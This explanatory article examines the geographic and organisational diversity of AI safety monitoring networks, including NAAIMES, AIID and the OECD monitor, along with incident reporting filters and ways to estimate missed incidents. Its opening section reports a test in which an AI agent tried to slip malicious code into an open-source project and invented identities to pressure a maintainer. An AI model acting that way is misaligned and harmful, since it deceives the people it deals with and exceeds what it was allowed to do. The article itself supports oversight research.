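# Geographic and organisational diversity in international AI safety monitoring networks

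## What AI safety monitoring networks are and who takes part

An AI safety monitoring network is a standing arrangement in which organisations in several countries collect or exchange information about the harms and risks of artificial intelligence (AI), or test for them. Some link government laboratories that run the same tests on the same AI model and compare results. Others keep public records of incidents, or carry warnings from one company's security team to another's. Most are only a few years old. They formed because AI products cross borders more easily than the bodies that oversee them. A company in California can release a model that people in Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta use the same day, and a fault first noticed in one city may well be present in the others.

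AI safety monitoring networks look for incidents, near misses, hazards and signals, which a real case helps to explain. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer autonomously. Wählisch (2026) recounts in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. If code like that gets in and does damage, the event is an *incident*, meaning that the development, use or failure of an AI system has led to harm. If the maintainer refuses and nobody comes to harm, it is a *near miss*. The test set-up was already a *hazard*, a condition that could plausibly lead to an incident, because the agent had live internet access and nobody was actively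 monitoring its actions. If laboratories in several countries reported agents inventing people to get past reviewers, the pattern would be a *signal*, which suggests a new or growing threat and calls for a closer look.

AI safety monitoring networks do four kinds of work: they collect incident reports, test models jointly, exchange information about threats, and alert others. Hardly any network does all four. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public record built from submissions that editors check. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which sorts news reports automatically. Companies have their own exchanges, including the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 members in August 2026 according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE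 guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Regional and civil-society networks include the ASEAN network in Southeast Asia and the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Latin American governments have agreed on a specialist group to monitor disinformation and AI, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*.

| Type of network | Who takes part | What goes in | What comes out |
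|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing network (NAAIMES) | Government institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union, with some outside help | Joint test results, testing methods, open problems | Guidance on how to test, findings from joint exercises |
| Public incident databases (AIID, AIM) | Anyone who submits a report, editors, and news outlets whose articles the databases pick up | Submitted cases, press reports | Searchable public records of incidents and hazards |
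| Company exchanges (Frontier Model Forum, Open Secure AI Alliance) | AI developers and other technology firms | Threats, weaknesses and misuse that companies find in their own systems | Warnings, mainly to other members, and proposed common practices |
| Regional and civil-society networks (ASEAN network, Latin American disinformation group) | Neighbouring governments, academics, technical specialists, campaigners | Local cases and evidence, often in local languages | Studies, practical tools, coordinated responses |

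### The government network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is the most official of these bodies, and its members are the easiest to identify. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, whatever its name.

The idea for the network came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). In September, however, US cabinet secretaries Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken confirmed that Kenya would be the final member instead. The network's only African member was therefore a political choice made before the first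 meeting.

That meeting took place in San Francisco, where the members launched the network on 21 November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the American institute became the chair. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and commits them to work together in four areas, which *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) summarises. These are research (working with the scientific community and sharing findings), testing (developing good practice for tests of advanced systems), guidance (reaching common ways to interpret test results) and inclusion (sharing information and technical tools so that more people and countries can take part in the science).

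By then the members had already run one joint test. They examined the general knowledge of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, along with its abilities in several languages and its tendency to bring in outside information when told to stick to a given text. Jackson reports that the exercise showed minor differences in method could affect the results. This finding explains much of what the network has done since. If Japan's laboratory rates a model safe and France's does not, neither can tell whether the model behaves differently in Japanese and French or whether the two teams ran the test differently, and they learn little from pooling their results until they settle that.

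A third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and the leakage of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

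When the members met in Vancouver that month, someone proposed dropping "safety" from the network's name, as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. Some members objected and the proposal failed, the head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. The members agreed to the change five months later in San Diego. The UK government's 9 December press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), announced the present name, a "re-focus" on the science of measurement, and the UK's new role as Network Coordinator.

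The network's membership stayed the same when its name changed, but its public emphasis shifted. The December announcement focuses on rigorous measurement and public trust in AI, and omits the 2024 aim of broadening participation. The United States states its motives more bluntly. According to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a notice from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, the country takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Part of the inclusion aim survives in the network's technical work. Early in 2026 the members listed eight points of agreement, set out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). The last is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's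 safeguards may work differently depending on where people use it. However, the network can test for more places without admitting members from them.

In July 2026 the network met again in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document covers computer-graded tests and is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure, then check that an existing test measures it. They should score every model's answers by the same criteria. They should also try to draw out a model's best performance, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look harmless.

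### Why NAAIMES is not an alarm system

That document does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, and experiments on whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. One would expect a new danger to turn up first in this kind of work. The network may get to it, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the next priority. But the output will still be guidance on method, because NAAIMES compares ways of testing. It has no public channel through which a hospital, a ministry or a user could report a harm, and it issues no public warnings. Its members may well warn each other in private, and would have little reason to publicise it.

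Events in the autumn of 2026 also suggest that many of those involved do not think an adequate international system for reporting serious AI incidents exists. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations* (2026) reports that in September a group of about twenty leaders, convened by Norway and Finland, called for shared reporting of serious safety incidents, among other things. In October, some 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). In November, governments and AI companies issued a declaration, published by the Élysée as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), in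 the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that the signatories want to base a common framework for evaluating models on the work of NAAIMES. They also promise to strengthen existing mechanisms for early warning and the notification of serious incidents, and to study whether to create a new one.

Wählisch points out that an institute may also be unable to make a company delay a release or strengthen its safeguards after finding a dangerous capability, and that it gets access to models only because companies choose to give it.

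Monitoring is therefore spread over several bodies, each of which has only part of the information. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Luo, a language spoken in western Kenya. Luo is a *low-resource language*, meaning that little digital text exists in it, and developers usually train and test their models less in such languages. A local newspaper might write about the advice, and AIM might pick up the article. A nurse might submit the case to AIID. The developer might notice odd conversations in its own records and tell other companies. Kenya's government could propose a joint test of medical advice in African languages. It is also possible that none of this happens and the chatbot keeps giving the advice.

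### Who is missing

The member list that AISI published in July 2026 has the same ten names as the one from November 2024. It does not include China, India, or any country in Latin America or the Middle East. Kenya is the only member from the *Global South*, the usual political label for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific.

The lack of a national AI safety institute only partly explains why some countries are outside the network. Wählisch lists eleven places that have set up comparable bodies: the ten members and India. India had an institute but no seat, even though the network planned a meeting at the India AI Impact Summit in early 2026. A full institute was also never strictly necessary, since the founding members included what the mission statement calls "government mandated offices". The lack of an institute explains more in Latin America,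 where a 2025 paper from CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank, was still discussing how Brazil might create one. The region is also underrepresented outside this network. A Latin American position paper published by Globethics in July 2026 lists scarce representation in the bodies that define technical standards among the gaps the region means to close.

Germany is the most likely new member. Its government decided in June 2026 to set up an institute and formally announced it on 31 August, and joint statements with the UK and France indicate that it should join the network (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Germany would add expertise and money but very little geographic diversity, since it is a rich European country that the EU's seat already covers in part.

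Newer initiatives have somewhat different members. The first six governments to sign the Paris Call were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Of these, only Canada and France have their own seats in NAAIMES, and none is from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

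### Ways of taking part

A body can take part in a network without belonging to it, so membership lists do not show all those that take part. Here, a *participant* is any body that supplies information, whether or not it has a say in decisions. Involvement can be divided into four levels.

A *deciding member* helps settle what the network does. In July 2025, for example, objections from some members were enough to stop the proposed name change. A *regular contributor* supplies data or labour under a continuing arrangement but has no vote. Australia's helpers in the third joint exercise come close to this: the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits the national science agency's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and an institute at the University of New South Wales. An *occasional source* contributes once or twice, like a nurse who submits a case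 to AIID, or a newspaper whose article AIM picks up without the newspaper's staff knowing. A *mere user*, such as a testing firm in Bogotá that downloads and follows the NAAIMES guidance, benefits from the network but is not a participant because it contributes nothing.

Before the network first met, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a proposal from the think tank IAPS, discussed a tiered structure as an alternative to simple in-or-out membership. It also discussed possibly including China and AI companies.

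A network can have members from many countries but few types of organisation, or the reverse. NAAIMES spans four continents and Australia, but all its deciding members are government bodies. A company exchange may have a hundred members and no ministry, hospital or trade union among them. Adding Brazil's government to NAAIMES would increase its diversity by country, while adding a patients' group from London would increase its diversity by type of organisation. There is no reason to expect the two additions to reveal the same problems.

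If a country has no recorded harms, little harm may occur there, perhaps because few people use the systems and *exposure*, the opportunity for harm, is low. Alternatively, harms may occur but never reach the record because *reporting propensity* is low. New participants are useful for detection if they raise *coverage*, the share of places, languages, sectors and types of system in which the network could notice a threat. They are much less useful if they repeat what others already send.

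Cost, secrecy, rivalry between states or the lack of an invitation may prevent that diversity, and these obstacles call for different remedies. India's case suggests that a missing institute is not always the cause.

A lack of diversity raises questions about a network's *legitimacy*, the belief, or the justified claim, that an institution has the right to do what it does. Someone has to choose which dangers to measure, and for whom, even in a technical body that bases its claim to authority on accurate measurement. For this reason, Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposes linking the institutes' work to the UN's new scientific panel, so that a more global understanding shapes what they measure and how.

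## How a harm becomes a recorded incident, and where it gets lost

A chatbot could give dangerous medical advice in Luo for months without any monitoring network recording it. Several steps lie between the harm and a public record, and most depend on a different person or organisation. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. An incident must pass all six to enter the database.

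### The six filters

*Detection* means that somebody notices the harm. If a man in western Kenya takes the dose the chatbot suggested and collapses the same evening, his family will notice. Probably nobody will notice two hundred people each waiting a few weeks longer to see a doctor, because no single case looks unusual. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, probably under-counts emotional dependence and subtle persuasion because they rarely produce one event that someone could report. Clinics, schools and researchers that follow groups of people over time could find such harms, but a network without these sources will mostly record sudden, visible ones.

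Someone then has to recognise that an AI system played a part, a step called *attribution*. The family may blame the pharmacy. In South Africa, the Global Center on AI Governance and the country's Human Sciences Research Council found that around two-thirds of people had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. They can still complain about a harm, but they may complain about an app, a clinic or a bank rather than AI. Someone refused a loan because of a scoring model has even less to go on, since perhaps only the bank knows that it uses one. The absence of local technical specialists and fact-checkers matters most at this step, because they can examine a suspicious app or recording and work out what produced it.

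*Recording* takes someone with the time, and preferably the duty, to write the case down and keep the evidence. The patient may delete the conversation, and a busy clinic may note only an overdose. Even in aviation, which has international rules on investigating accidents, only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) takes this figure from a working paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The paper attributes the gap to a lack of capacity and uneven compliance with the rules. Few countries have anyone whose job is to investigate AI accidents, so reporting on them is probably worse. Many cases will leave no usable record in countries without a public body that has investigators and a budget.

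Many records go no further because whoever holds them does not pass them on. This is the *disclosure* filter, and AI companies are the most obvious example. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse reports that stay inside the company. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that supplied or used the AI systems, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Fear of liability is one reason. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, adds that organisations lack incentives to report and that voluntary participation leads to under-reporting in critical infrastructure.

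Existing laws do little to make AI incidents public. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish those reports. California's law doesn't require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, they found no jurisdiction besides these two and New York, whose law takes effect in 2027, that required or even encouraged reports of AI incidents specifically. The missing participant may therefore also be a regulator willing to publish the reports it receives. Victims seldom report incidents themselves. In all 1,331 cases involving children, the account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than the child.

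Suppose a local radio station does report the Luo case. The report still has to get into a database (*capture*). For that, someone who follows Luo media must submit it, or an automatic monitor must cover the station. A database with no local contributors, no editors who read Luo and no local news organisations among its sources will probably miss it.

The case also has to fall within the database's *scope*, as set by its definition of an incident. A poisoned patient fits easily. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families, is harder to fit. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues cannot say exactly when that harm began or ended, or whether it counts as one incident or one for every family. AIID does accept harms that affect a whole society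 without visibly injuring an individual, but its editors find them the hardest to analyse and compare. Welfare organisations, trade unions and governments outside the rich countries deal with many harms of this kind. Definitions written without these groups are more likely to exclude such harms.

### How AIID and AIM collect incidents

Anyone can submit a report to AIID through a form on its website, usually with a link to a news article. Editors check the submission, decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near miss, and group reports of the same event under one incident. Most submissions have come from a small group of people. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had made the other 934.

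Even 123 overstates the breadth. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters send a single report while a handful send hundreds, and that the most active are or were AIID editors. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database as of May 2024.

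Most contributors send in articles they come across in their ordinary reading, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search in other languages. AIID's reach therefore depends heavily on what a small group reads. In 2024 the Guardian, the Verge, the New York Times and the Washington Post supplied the most reports. AIID tends to miss news in languages that nobody in the group follows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance that uses AIID as one measure of incidents, suggests that under-reporting also grows as AI becomes routine and its failures attract less coverage.

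AIM uses software instead of volunteers. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. AIM takes the clusters with AI-related tags. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article in the same way, and if the articles' labels differ from the cluster's, AIM uses the most common one. Another model fills in the country, the type of harm and other details from three articles, which the software picks by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. Finally, the software looks for existing entries about the same event and merges them.

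This produces a much bigger collection. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while AIID held 1,460 incidents. By November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined. But the OECD draws on what it calls reputable international news outlets and acknowledges that the result is probably only a subset of what happens. Nobody can yet submit a case that the press has missed, though the OECD is preparing to accept open submissions. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing a case.

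AIM can also overcount harms. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to enter as a separate event, so coverage of a lawsuit or an investigation months later can turn one harm into several. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

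The automatic labels can also be wrong. An OECD monitor entry of 9 November 2026 concerns a warning from the police commissioner of Hyderabad, India. Its summary mentions "significant financial fraud" by hackers who use AI agents, yet the software classed the entry as a hazard on the grounds that no actual harm had occurred.

The two methods produce rather different sets of records. Allmendinger and colleagues merged AIID and AIM with a third database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). After removing duplicates and entries without harm, they had 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from AIM alone. But all three databases rely mainly on the press, so a harm that no journalist covers is unlikely to be in any of them.

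### How the losses multiply

An incident has to pass every filter to be recorded, so the pass rates multiply. The table illustrates this with invented figures for two imaginary countries, A and B. AI causes 1,000 harms in each.

| Filter | Pass rate in A | Harms left in A | Pass rate in B | Harms left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.8 | 800 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Attribution | 0.7 | 560 | 0.4 | 200 |
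| Recording | 0.9 | 504 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Disclosure | 0.6 | 302 | 0.3 | 36 |
| Capture | 0.7 | 212 | 0.3 | 11 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 191 | 0.9 | 10 |

A and B had the same number of harms, but the database ends up with about 191 incidents for A and about 10 for B, a nearly twentyfold difference. This gap arises even though the share of harms that passes any single filter is less than two and a half times as high for A as for B.

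Repairing only one filter therefore also closes little of the gap between A and B. If a database recruits contributors in B and raises its capture rate there from 0.3 to A's 0.7, B's total rises from about 10 to 23, still less than an eighth of A's. If B's companies and hospitals also disclose cases at A's rate, the total reaches 45.

Pass rates differ between kinds of harm as well as between countries. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and is very likely to enter a database. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. B's ten incidents are therefore a poor sample of its 1,000 harms, because most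 of the ten will be sudden, public and easy to blame on AI.

### What the regional shares can and cannot prove

Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population, but a much smaller share of recorded AI incidents. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, reports that between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM and 4.2% of those in AIID.

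Agarwal and Nene found that three countries accounted for about 60% of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024: the United States (46.9%), the United Kingdom (6.5%) and China (5.9%). India, with about as many people as China, had 2.3%. These figures cover both where an incident originated and where it mainly took effect, so some of the American share may be harm that American products did elsewhere.

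It is tempting to treat such shares as a measure of under-reporting, but a count of incidents combines three factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

If exposure is the number of times people use a system, the harm rate is the number of harms per use. Reporting propensity is the combined pass rate of all six filters, about 0.19 in A and 0.01 in B. B had ten recorded incidents because reporting there was very poor. A country that reported as well as A would also record ten incidents if it had only 51 harms, perhaps because people there use AI about a twentieth as much. Nobody could tell from the counts alone which country had few harms and which had poor reporting.

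*AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) found that the United States, China and the United Kingdom had the most incidents in AIID, and linked this to how far AI had developed there. Iradukunda instead emphasises gaps in reporting, arguing that many harms never reach the databases because the databases rely on public reports, and the monitoring of AI harms in Africa is severely underdeveloped.

Suppose lower AI use alone explained Africa's small share of recorded incidents, with harm rates and the likelihood of reporting the same everywhere. AIM's 1.3% would then mean that the average African uses AI about one-eighteenth as much as the average person elsewhere, while AIID's 4.2% would mean about one-fifth as much. Both figures cannot be right, because they cover the same continent and period. Most of the threefold difference must therefore come from how the databases collect and count incidents.

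AIID's editors deliberately scan African news sources and fact-checking services, which probably explains part of the difference from AIM. AIM also takes in much general business news, such as 850 job cuts at the Australian airline Qantas, which lowers the share of incidents from regions with less press coverage. Iradukunda argues that the imbalance is structural and not a failure of the databases. That seems only partly true if the share depends this much on how incidents are collected. None of this shows how much of the remaining gap comes from under-reporting and how much from lower use of AI.

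The kinds of harm on record do not settle it either. Most of the African incidents involve deepfakes, scams and fraud, and Iradukunda suggests that these are easier to discover than harms inside institutions. That may well be true, but AIID as a whole is also skewed towards these harms. An earlier count in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 329 incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was to generate deepfake videos.

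Trends over time raise the same difficulty because press attention shifts. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* therefore treats AIM's data as a record of coverage, showing which themes gain or lose attention.

Mengesha and colleagues show why it helps to separate the factors. They estimated that Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm therefore grew by about two-thirds, while the harm rate fell from 60% to about 33%. Matching incidents in AIID rose from 2 to 12 over the same period, which on its own would suggest that the problem had become six times worse.

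These estimates are rough, partly because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They were possible only because OpenAI had published some figures and others had estimated how many Americans use chatbots. A similar estimate for Kenya or Nigeria would need equivalent local data, although statistical methods can sometimes help estimate missing data.

### From record to alert

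A harm that passes all six filters may still prompt no action, because someone has to decide that it is serious enough to involve other countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for this decision and applies them to ten documented incidents. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm is, whether it can spread across borders and whether it is reversible. Five incidents qualified for escalation, which requires countries to coordinate a response. Two qualified for an alert, which involves sharing information or offering support, and three qualified for neither.

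The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a cyber-espionage campaign by Chinese-linked hackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code. The team compared its results with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and found four features of existing rules that lead to missed harms.

Most of the rules apply only after harm has happened. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may notice the theft but will probably never learn what the thieves do with the model in another country. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require notification of even a single case of smallpox.

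Rules also tend to apply to incidents one at a time. At the peak of one episode, people were using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. On a five-level severity scale, one image might score 2 or 3, while the pattern across millions of images reaches 4 or 5. Gomez and colleagues report that pooling the images pushed the case over the severity threshold, but also, somewhat inconsistently, that it did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm on the scale's own definitions. Either way, a rule applied to each image separately would have missed the case. EU financial rules, by contrast, already require firms to combine related computer failures that share a cause.

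Some thresholds are too vague to apply, and others are too high. One of the AI Act's criteria is whether an event infringes EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a developer cannot easily test. Under SB 53, an event must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. Those figures are clear, but a security breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall below them. A fixed dollar threshold also makes damage in poorer places less likely to count, because far more must be destroyed to reach $1 billion where homes and businesses are worth less.

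Harms with no clear beginning or end are the hardest to treat as incidents. Gomez and colleagues interpret OpenAI's figures to mean that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A reporting rule would either be triggered constantly by this harm or never record it. The study proposes a method from finance, where firms measure fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

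Ten incidents cannot show how often such failures occur. The team was also testing criteria it had designed itself, and others might make its judgement calls differently. The criticisms of the two laws are firmer because they rest largely on the legal texts.

Who takes part also affects alerts. One of the three discarded incidents was an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If investigators had found that a chatbot gave real help with the weapon, the criteria would have called for immediate escalation, even without proof of harm. Whether investigators link an incident to AI can therefore decide whether other countries get a warning.

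Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, report that some clusters of incidents, such as state-run influence campaigns, left no signal in any developer's systems. Only intelligence services and investigative journalists found them, so an exchange made up solely of AI companies would have had nothing to share about them.

The proposal to watch for changes against a baseline also depends on good reporting. Gomez and colleagues warn that the number of recorded AI incidents is still small and that reliable baselines will take sustained data collection. The problem is worse for a country like B. If harms in both countries rose by a fifth, A would gain about 38 recorded incidents, enough to prompt questions, but B would gain only two.

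## Estimating what a network misses and what a new participant would add

A network cannot list the incidents it has missed, but fairly simple arithmetic can give a rough idea of how many there are and whether one more participant would find them.

### The chance that somebody notices

Suppose several observers are watching for the same event. Observer i notices it with probability pᵢ and misses it with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the observers work independently, the chance that all of them miss the event is the product of their separate chances of missing it. The chance that at least one notices is therefore

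P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means "multiply together for every observer". Two observers who each notice half of all events will both miss a quarter of them (0.5 × 0.5), so together they catch 75%. A third raises this to 87.5%.

Suppose that 80% of threats arise in region A and 20% in region B, and that each observer independently notices half of the threats in its own region and none elsewhere. Ten observers in A miss one in 1,024 of A's threats but all of B's, so the network catches about 80% of all threats. If one of the ten moves to B, the network still catches almost all of A's threats and also catches half of B's, which brings the total to about 90%.

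| Observers in A | Observers in B | Share of all threats noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 89.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 94.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

The tenth observer in A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the first in B adds ten points. Even a first observer in B that noticed only one in 200 local events would add more than the tenth observer in A. NAAIMES resembles the second row, with nine rich members and Kenya, but it compares tests and does not look for events, and one country can hardly cover the whole Global South.

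A new network can still reasonably begin where most threats arise. If A already has two observers, a third there adds ten points, the same as a first observer in B. Spreading out is better only once A is well covered.

All of this assumes that the observers are independent, and often they are not. Suppose that all ten observers in A rely on one newspaper, which covers 60% of A's events, and that each of them picks up five-sixths of the events it covers. Each observer still notices half of A's events, but together they can notice at most 60%, so the share of all threats that the network catches falls from 80% to 48%. An eleventh observer who relied on the same newspaper would add almost nothing. An office in B would also add almost nothing if it read only that newspaper and the newspaper did not cover B. A new member country therefore adds little to detection unless it brings sources that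 the others lack.

Even new sources may mostly confirm what others have already found. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) compares VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects from medicines and vaccines, with two American databases and a Japanese one. VigiBase contains more than half of the reports in the main American database, so it is unsurprising that about two-thirds of the drug-reaction pairs that look suspicious in VigiBase also look suspicious there. More surprisingly, 92% of Japan's reports appear in none of the other databases, yet 87% of the suspicious pairs they produce also turn up elsewhere. Finding the same pattern in a second country makes a suspicion more credible but doesn't add a new one.

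### Estimating the incidents that no list contains

*Capture–recapture* is a way to estimate a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 100 incidents appear in both. The first database therefore contains two-thirds of the incidents in the second (100 of 150). If the second is a fair sample of everything that happened, the first must contain about two-thirds of all incidents, and 200 is two-thirds of 300. In general,

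estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) ÷ number in common

The two databases hold 250 different incidents between them, so about 50 are missing from both.

Such a correction can change a comparison between groups as well as a total. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) compares rates of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, after the 1991 Gulf War among military personnel who had been deployed to it and those who had not. The recorded rates were 0.57 cases per 100,000 people a year among the deployed and 0.38 among the others. The correction raised these to 0.76 and 0.44. The apparent extra risk among the deployed rose from 50% to about 73% because the lists had missed a larger share of their cases. Recorded AI incidents could mislead in the same way if reporting is worst where harm is most common. The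 correction is not very precise, though, as six models gave estimates ranging from 40 to 53 ALS cases among the deployed.

The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, which is a serious problem for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same sources. If the true total in the example were 600, independent lists of 200 and 150 incidents would have about 50 in common. But if both lists depend on the same English-language news, they will tend to include a scandal reported in the Guardian and miss a case reported only on a Luo radio station. The overlap might then be 100, and the formula would give an estimate of 300, half the true total.

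Other errors push the estimate up. If an editor doesn't notice that two differently worded entries describe the same incident, the overlap looks too small and the total too large. AIM's duplicates have a similar effect unless someone removes them. An estimate from AIID and AIM is therefore not necessarily a safe minimum, although it would be if shared news coverage were the only source of error.

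A more serious limitation is that the estimate leaves out kinds of harm that have no chance of entering either list. If a lender's model wrongly refuses 10,000 applicants who never learn that the model exists, the counts in the example stay at 200, 150 and 100, and the estimate stays at 300.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) deals with the same problem for deaths at sea. It records which of several reporting systems captured each incident, then estimates the unrecorded ones separately for each period or region. Incidents that every system missed are absent from the data, so their likelihood has to come from a statistical model. Separate estimates by region would make sense for AI too, but they would need a second list drawn from different sources, such as court files, hospital records or complaints to a consumer regulator.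 A third database compiled from the press would help much less.

For harms too private or diffuse for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. They treat the incident databases as a lower bound on most kinds of harm.

### How a pooled database can hide a local problem

Pooling reports from different regions can hide a problem concentrated in one of them, an effect called *signal dilution*. Suppose a network receives 9,900 reports about a chatbot from region A, of which 50 describe a certain failure, and 100 from region B, of which 10 describe it. The failure appears in 0.5% of A's reports and 10% of B's. The pooled rate is 60 out of 10,000, or 0.6%, which is close to A's. An analyst who looks only at the total will miss B's problem, even though B has joined the network and reported it.

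Pooling is nevertheless the main reason to have an international database. A failure reported once in each of twenty countries looks like bad luck until someone combines the reports and sees the pattern. According to *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*, the WHO set up its drug-monitoring programme in 1968 because detecting rare reactions requires wide population coverage. VigiBase, the programme's database, held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, and its analysts have had to deal with both effects.

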